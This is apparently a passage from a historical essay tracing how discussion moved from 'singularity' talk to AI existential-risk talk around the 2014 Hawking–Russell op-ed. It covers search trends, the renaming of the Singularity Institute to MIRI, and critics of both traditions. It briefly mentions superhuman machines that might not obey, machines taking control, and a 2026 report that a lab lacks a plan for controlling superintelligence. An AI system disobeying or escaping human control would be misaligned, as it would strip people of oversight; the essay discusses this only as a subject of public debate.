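Google Trends, which tracks what people search for, has a different weakness, which is that its scores are relative. As Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022) explain in *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*, 100 marks the highest point on a given chart, 50 means half as popular, and 0 means too little data. In their chart for February 2021, "AI" scores 61 and "cyber risk" scores 3, which gives the ratio between them but not how many people searched for either. One big event can therefore make everything else on the chart look small.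 For "superintelligence", that event was apparently the 2020 comedy film *Superintelligence*. A chart for "singularity" in spring 2014 would have a similar problem, because Warner Bros. was promoting *Transcendence* with a trailer of that name.

Newspaper archives suggest that 2014 was a modest beginning. In Nexis, a large database of press articles, mentions of "superintelligence" first rose around 2014 and then rose almost vertically around 2022.

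The people most worried about AI had been deliberately changing their vocabulary for some time. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, called his 2012 timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. His online book *Facing the Singularity* became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* in 2013. Bostrom explained at the start of *Superintelligence* that he would avoid the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations". He had been working on the book for years before the op-ed appeared, and the op-ed wasn't the reason he objected to the word.

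### Speakers

Famous people had warned about intelligent machines before 2014 without changing public discussion for long. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* after a conversation with Kurzweil alarmed him. The essay, which urged researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, caused a considerable stir. Hawking gave a warning to *Focus* in 2001, and Martin Rees published *Our Final Hour* in 2003. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", but hardly anyone outside the field read it.

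In April 2014, for the first time, Russell, the co-author of AI's standard textbook, warned a general audience about AI alongside Hawking, the most famous scientist alive. This is the strongest evidence that the shift happened that month, and it would be stronger if journalists had noticed Russell. Most headlines named only Hawking, so much of the public heard a physicist worrying about computers, as it had in 2001.

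Accounts written a few years later often leave the op-ed out. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, an article for university teachers, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) place the warnings from prominent scientists and engineers after Bostrom's "highly influential" book, then quote Musk and Gates. *Inteligência artificial, ética e sociedade*, IEA/USP's proposal for a research group at the University of São Paulo, opens with Hawking's BBC interview and the open letter of January 2015. Pueyo, however, gives the op-ed its own entry in a chronology of superintelligence and says it "attracted much attention" to the issue. Galanos's chronology begins in 2014, so it can't show whether 2013 was any different.

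Singularity talk also didn't give way completely, because Kurzweil stayed in the debate. In December 2014 he responded to Hawking and Musk in *Time* with "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". He thought the AI field could follow the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering. He was as hopeful as before, but he was now responding to concerns that others had raised.

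The bigger change in who was speaking came later, from inside the field. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers, and by 2026 current staff at leading AI companies were doing the same. When a warning from Jacob Coxon spread online in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers at the company supported the account. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians of both parties had reacted. Fortune compared the episode with four earlier ones and found that none had drawn such a quick response from both parties.

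### Institutions

The institutions changed before April 2014. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had spent years building a community, which now included enough qualified people to hire if it could raise the money. It had already published more than 30 research papers and planned to spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013.

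After changing its name, MIRI also moved its website from singularity.org to intelligence.org. When the new site opened in February, MIRI (2013) said the design reflected its recent shift away from "movement-building". One supporter welcomed the new name because "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

This was the closest thing to a literal handoff, but it was people who feared superhuman machines who gave up the word "singularity", along with their yearly conference, to people who looked forward to such machines. Singularity University, whose founding sponsors included Google, Cisco and Nokia, promoted what it called exponential technologies and had no reason to stop using the word. The motive for the change was partly commercial, but it still meant that the best-known AI safety institute no longer had "singularity" in its name.

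Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek listed four institutes in their op-ed. Only two of them existed in April 2012, and one of those was still called the Singularity Institute. A third, the Cambridge centre, launched that November with "existential risk" in its name.

These are the dates with the best claim to be the turning point:

| Date | Event | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | The Cambridge centre launches | Prominent academics treat AI as a threat to humanity | The centre has no premises or long-term funding |
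| December 2012 to January 2013 | The Singularity Institute gives up its conference and becomes MIRI | The main group working on AI safety drops the word | The change is partly about branding, and the mission stays the same |
| April 2014 | The op-ed | A leading AI researcher warns the general public | Headlines credit Hawking, and Twitter changes months later |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | It explains the danger at length and avoids "singularity" | Bostrom had been showing people the manuscript since 2011 |
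| August to October 2014 | Musk's warnings | They reach a huge audience just before Twitter changes | They add little to Bostrom's argument |
| December 2014 | Hawking's BBC interview | It fits the Twitter evidence best | Hawking had said much the same in 2001 |

The date depends on which change one means. The specialists reorganised themselves in 2012 and 2013, and the wider public seems to have caught on at the end of 2014. April 2014 falls between the two and is the best date only for Russell's appearance as a public critic of his own field's complacency.

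### Tone

Early singularity writers already saw danger, so the change was not one from hope to fear. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile", and Vinge thought such a machine might kill everyone. Pueyo describes Vinge's attitude as a deep and deterministic pessimism, and traces the worry back to an 1863 article in a New Zealand newspaper. Its writer, who signed himself Cellarius, observed that machines were evolving far faster than animals. He concluded that unless people turned back from industrialisation, they would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

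Academic work on the singularity mixed curiosity with alarm. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) opens with Vinge's prediction that soon after people create superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended". But most of its section titles suggest more curiosity than alarm. They cover what the singularity would look like from inside and outside, whether intelligence has an upper limit, and what a virtual life would be worth. The computer scientist Amnon Eden and colleagues put together *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a collection of essays with a whole part on the risks of superintelligence and how to build "friendly" AI.

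The fear therefore predates 2014. The op-ed also differs from Vinge in tone, because it says that research now could improve the outcome. Vinge doubted that any safeguard would work and gave readers almost nothing to do. The op-ed was a move toward precaution, but again not the first. Yudkowsky's institute had been working on safe AI for more than a decade, and Joy had asked scientists to stop, so the idea that people could act on the risk was new mainly to newspaper readers.

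People also kept making predictions. The op-ed gives no date for superintelligence, which is unusual in both the singularity and AI risk traditions. Twelve years later, people who worry about AI, including Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo, give many dates and percentages, and in that respect sound more like Kurzweil than like the op-ed.

### Three readings of the evidence

None of the evidence on word use shows a jump from singularity talk to AI risk talk in April 2014, and the study with quarterly dates puts the jump late in the year. Readers at the time didn't think the subject had changed, either. Giant Freakin Robot told its readers that Hawking was talking about the Singularity. The case for April rests on the events of one weekend, when a studio released a film about the singularity, and a leading AI researcher and the world's best-known scientist replied with a call for research on risk.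 Within nine months that research had a conference and funding.

A gradual change fits the evidence better than a sudden one. Newspaper coverage of AI began rising in 2009. The institutes took on new names and new work in 2012 and 2013. Russell went public in April 2014, Bostrom made the argument in July, and Musk and Hawking had brought it an audience by December. On this reading, the op-ed was one fairly important step among several.

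Serious writers also had reasons to abandon the word "singularity" gradually. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that careful accounts of the singularity all share three features: superintelligence, accelerating change, and a break after which the old ways of understanding events no longer work. But these accounts lead to opposite forecasts, with machines becoming among the greatest threats to human existence or people using technology to enhance themselves and overcome disease and old age. The word therefore doesn't help someone who wants to warn about the machines, because much of the audience associates it with eternal life. Eden thought that films had added to the problem by linking the word to robot uprisings, so writers on the real risks tried to distance themselves from it.

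Gradual explanations are hard to refute, because almost any series of events looks gradual if you list enough of them. But this one can be tested. If people worried about AI risk stopped using the word "singularity" because it embarrassed them, they should have stopped before the public lost interest in it, and they did.

The remaining possibility is that AI risk talk did not replace singularity talk, and more respected people simply repeated an old argument. Much supports this view. The op-ed's central passage comes from Good by way of Tegmark, and Eden's 2016 report still classed the op-ed as writing about the singularity. Eden also quoted the op-ed's phrase "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity" without "best", much as some journalists had left the benefits out of their quotations.

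Several critics of both singularity talk and AI risk talk take this view. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, treats predictions of the singularity and studies of existential risk as parts of one speculative tradition, which draws on science fiction and religious longing and suits the technology industry. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a similar connection in 2024 with TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of overlapping movements. The S stands for singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should work toward a good one. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, uses their account to explain who promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The critics are right that the movements are connected. Bostrom, for instance, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

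The two arguments may still differ despite their shared history. Grba describes the singularity as a benevolent merging of people and machines and names Vinge as one of the people who developed the idea, but Vinge expected something much worse. Whether the old and new arguments are the same depends on what was added after 2014 and on how people's use of the word "singularity" changed.

### What happened to the word

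Academics kept using the word "singularity", often as a name for the danger. In 2015 MIT Press published *The Technological Singularity* by Murray Shanahan, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference a few months earlier. Burton and colleagues titled a section of their 2017 article "Should We Worry About Superintelligence and the Singularity?" and answered that the singularity was probably a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes. Radanliev and colleagues named both the singularity and its risks in the title of a 2022 publication. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still discusses superintelligence and human extinction under the heading "Singularity". In a study of British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Horváthová counted the singularity and machines taking control among the themes of existential risk.

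Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in June 2024. He still predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and still concluded that people will merge with their machines. He also kept a chapter on the dangers, now called "Peril". He had always treated the risks as part of the singularity, so he never moved from one topic to the other.

Singularity talk and AI risk talk hardly exclude each other, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used both. In February 2015, while the warnings by Musk and Hawking were still fresh, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June 2025, in a post called "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "the takeoff has started", forecast AI's abilities for each of the next few years, and predicted that people would get used to one wonder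 after another. If April 2014 had begun a lasting change from prediction to precaution, someone in Altman's position should have moved from singularity talk to risk talk instead. Musk, who had given some of the loudest warnings in 2014, wrote on X in January 2026, "We have entered the Singularity".

Ordinary people still look the word up too. Exploding Topics' *Ai singularity* estimated a search volume of 9,900 for that phrase in September 2025, up more than sixfold, compared with 2,900 in its *Ai superintelligence*. These are rough figures from a marketing company, and many people interested in superintelligence would search for it without adding "AI". The figures still suggest that the public has not forgotten the singularity.

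All this counts against the idea that AI risk talk replaced singularity talk, in April 2014 or at any other time. It only partly supports the view that only the speakers changed, because the argument changed too. Bostrom and Russell, drawing partly on older work, explained why a superhuman machine might not obey, which the op-ed had not done. Researchers have since tested parts of that explanation in experiments. Even "The Gentle Singularity" puts solving the alignment problem, getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Kurzweil's programme in 2005 did not put that problem first.

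The word "singularity" has also acquired narrower meanings. The "software-only singularity" that Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo debated in November 2026 is Good's intelligence explosion with a restriction on hardware. It keeps the term Vinge made popular but doesn't include Kurzweil's merger with machines or Vinge's limit on what anyone can predict.
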